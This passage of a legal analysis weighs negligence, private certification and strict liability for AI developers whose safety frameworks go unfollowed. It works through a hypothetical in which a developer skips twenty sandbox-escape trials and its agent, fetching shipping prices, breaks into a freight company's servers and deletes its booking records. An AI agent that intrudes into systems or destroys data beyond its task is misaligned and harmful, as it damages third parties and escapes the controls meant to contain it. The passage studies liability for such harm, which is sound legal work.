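A dated framework records what one developer considered necessary and feasible before anyone was hurt. A jury can start from that record instead of reconstructing the practice of 2026 from expert testimony in 2030. The developer may have been wrong, however, and a jury might too readily treat a failure to follow the framework as proof of carelessness. A judge can instruct jurors that the framework is only evidence, but it is hard to know how well such instructions work.

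Ball's alternative depends on the private bodies setting adequate standards. If developers choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, they will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and an injured person would then lose a lawsuit because of a standard that nobody independent had judged adequate. The government could revoke a lenient body's licence, but it would need some of the expertise it lacks, and that lack is one reason for relying on private bodies.

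### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its models caused even if it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for extending it to advanced AI. The jury would not have to decide whether a test was reasonable, so Ball's main objection would largely disappear. Plaintiffs would not have to prove fault, so they would no longer need to show that a developer broke its own framework.

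Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. He would use punitive damages in smaller cases to make companies take the larger risk into account. Suppose that a careless practice carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, but a bankrupt company would never pay most of it. Suppose also that the same practice has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a small accident that the company could pay for. Charging it an extra $2 billion after the small accident would restore the incentive, because 1/20 × $2 billion is $100 million. (These figures are invented, and Weil's own calculation is more refined.)

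A court would probably not award that much. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the small accident had cost $4 million, the extra $2 billion would be 500 times as much.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because models also benefit people who never pay the developer. A new drug might save thousands of lives while the company whose model helped find it earns only a subscription fee. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Negligence lets a jury consider those wider benefits.

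Strict liability would give developers less reason to avoid documenting dangers, because a company that has to pay whether or not it knew of a danger loses less by investigating it. Its records would still matter for causation and punitive damages, so some of the incentive not to keep them would remain.

### A skipped test

The following case is hypothetical. A California developer's framework promises that before giving an agent access to the internet, the developer will run twenty trials in which the agent tries to break out of a sealed environment, and will delay release if the agent succeeds even once. To meet a launch date, the developer skips the trials. A month later, a customer asks the agent to collect shipping prices. The agent breaks into a freight company's servers to get the prices and deletes the company's booking records. The freight company, which had never dealt with the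 developer or read the framework, loses $4 million, mostly in cancelled orders.

**Duty.** The framework gives the freight company little help in establishing a duty, because courts are reluctant to turn a public commitment into a duty to a stranger who did not rely on it. The company would instead invoke the general duty not to create unreasonable risks, but its type of loss makes that difficult. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage facility recover lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. The freight company would have to argue that deleted records are damaged property, and American courts have disagreed on that question. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help the company, since breaking into a computer system closely resembles a crime.

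The framework is most useful for deciding breach. It shows that the developer foresaw that an agent might break out and considered the trials practicable. Hand's formula compares the cost of the trials with the expected loss they would have averted. If the trials and the delay would have cost $200,000 and averted a quarter of the $2 million expected loss from break-ins by this agent, the developer should have spent $200,000 to save $500,000. If they would have averted only a twentieth, or $100,000, the developer could reasonably have skipped them, despite its promise.

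The developer would also argue that it had set itself a stricter rule than the law required. California courts let a jury hear about a defendant's own safety rules, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), but those rules do not determine the standard of care. Virginia courts have traditionally kept such rules from the jury, reasoning that a company cannot set the legal standard for itself and should not be penalized for adopting a stricter one.

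**Causation.** The plaintiff must show that the trials would probably have prevented the loss. If the agent breaks out in a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that twenty trials would have revealed the problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>.

The trials would have had about an 88% chance of finding an escape if the agent escapes 10% of the time, and about an 18% chance if it escapes 1% of the time. The chance passes 50% when the escape rate, *p*, is about 3.4%. If the developer has kept the model, experts can run the trials now and estimate *p*, which nobody could do for a barge that had already sunk.

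The framework's precise wording helps the plaintiff again, because it specifies the number of trials and what would have followed from an escape. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", the experts would first have to agree on a test. The developer could still argue that it would have fixed a different flaw during the delay and released the agent anyway.

Hurwitz and Lu's seven questions bring out several further points:

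| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | In negligence, the skipped trials are directly relevant. In a strict liability claim about the agent's design, they reveal little about the agent itself. |
| What is the framework supposed to prove? | Knowledge and feasibility, which it proves well. It is weaker evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done. |
| Where did it come from? | The developer wrote it, so it can hardly call the test impractical. If competitors run the same trials, the plaintiff can also argue from industry custom. |
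| Does it apply to this defendant and risk? | It applies to the defendant. But if it covers only catastrophic risks, the developer will say that the trials had nothing to do with deleted bookings. |
| When was it published? | The version in force at release is the relevant one. California does not let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove negligence. |
| Is the real argument about an expert? | Largely, because the result may depend on whose estimate of *p* the jury believes. |
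| Does it have more force than evidence? | Possibly, through SB 53. |

The last answer depends on negligence per se, which in California creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, so skipping the trials may have broken the statute as well as the promise. The freight company could then try to invoke the presumption instead of using the broken promise only as evidence of negligence. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to show that it did what a careful company trying to obey the law would have done.

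The attempt would probably fail, because the doctrine covers only the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent, and SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes. The freight company could reply that an agent's escape is the same danger whether it destroys one company's bookings or a power grid, but a judge would have to read the statute's purpose very broadly to accept this. The attorney general would have a much easier case, because if the framework was the one SB 53 requires, the state could seek a penalty for the skipped trials even if the agent had never harmed anyone.
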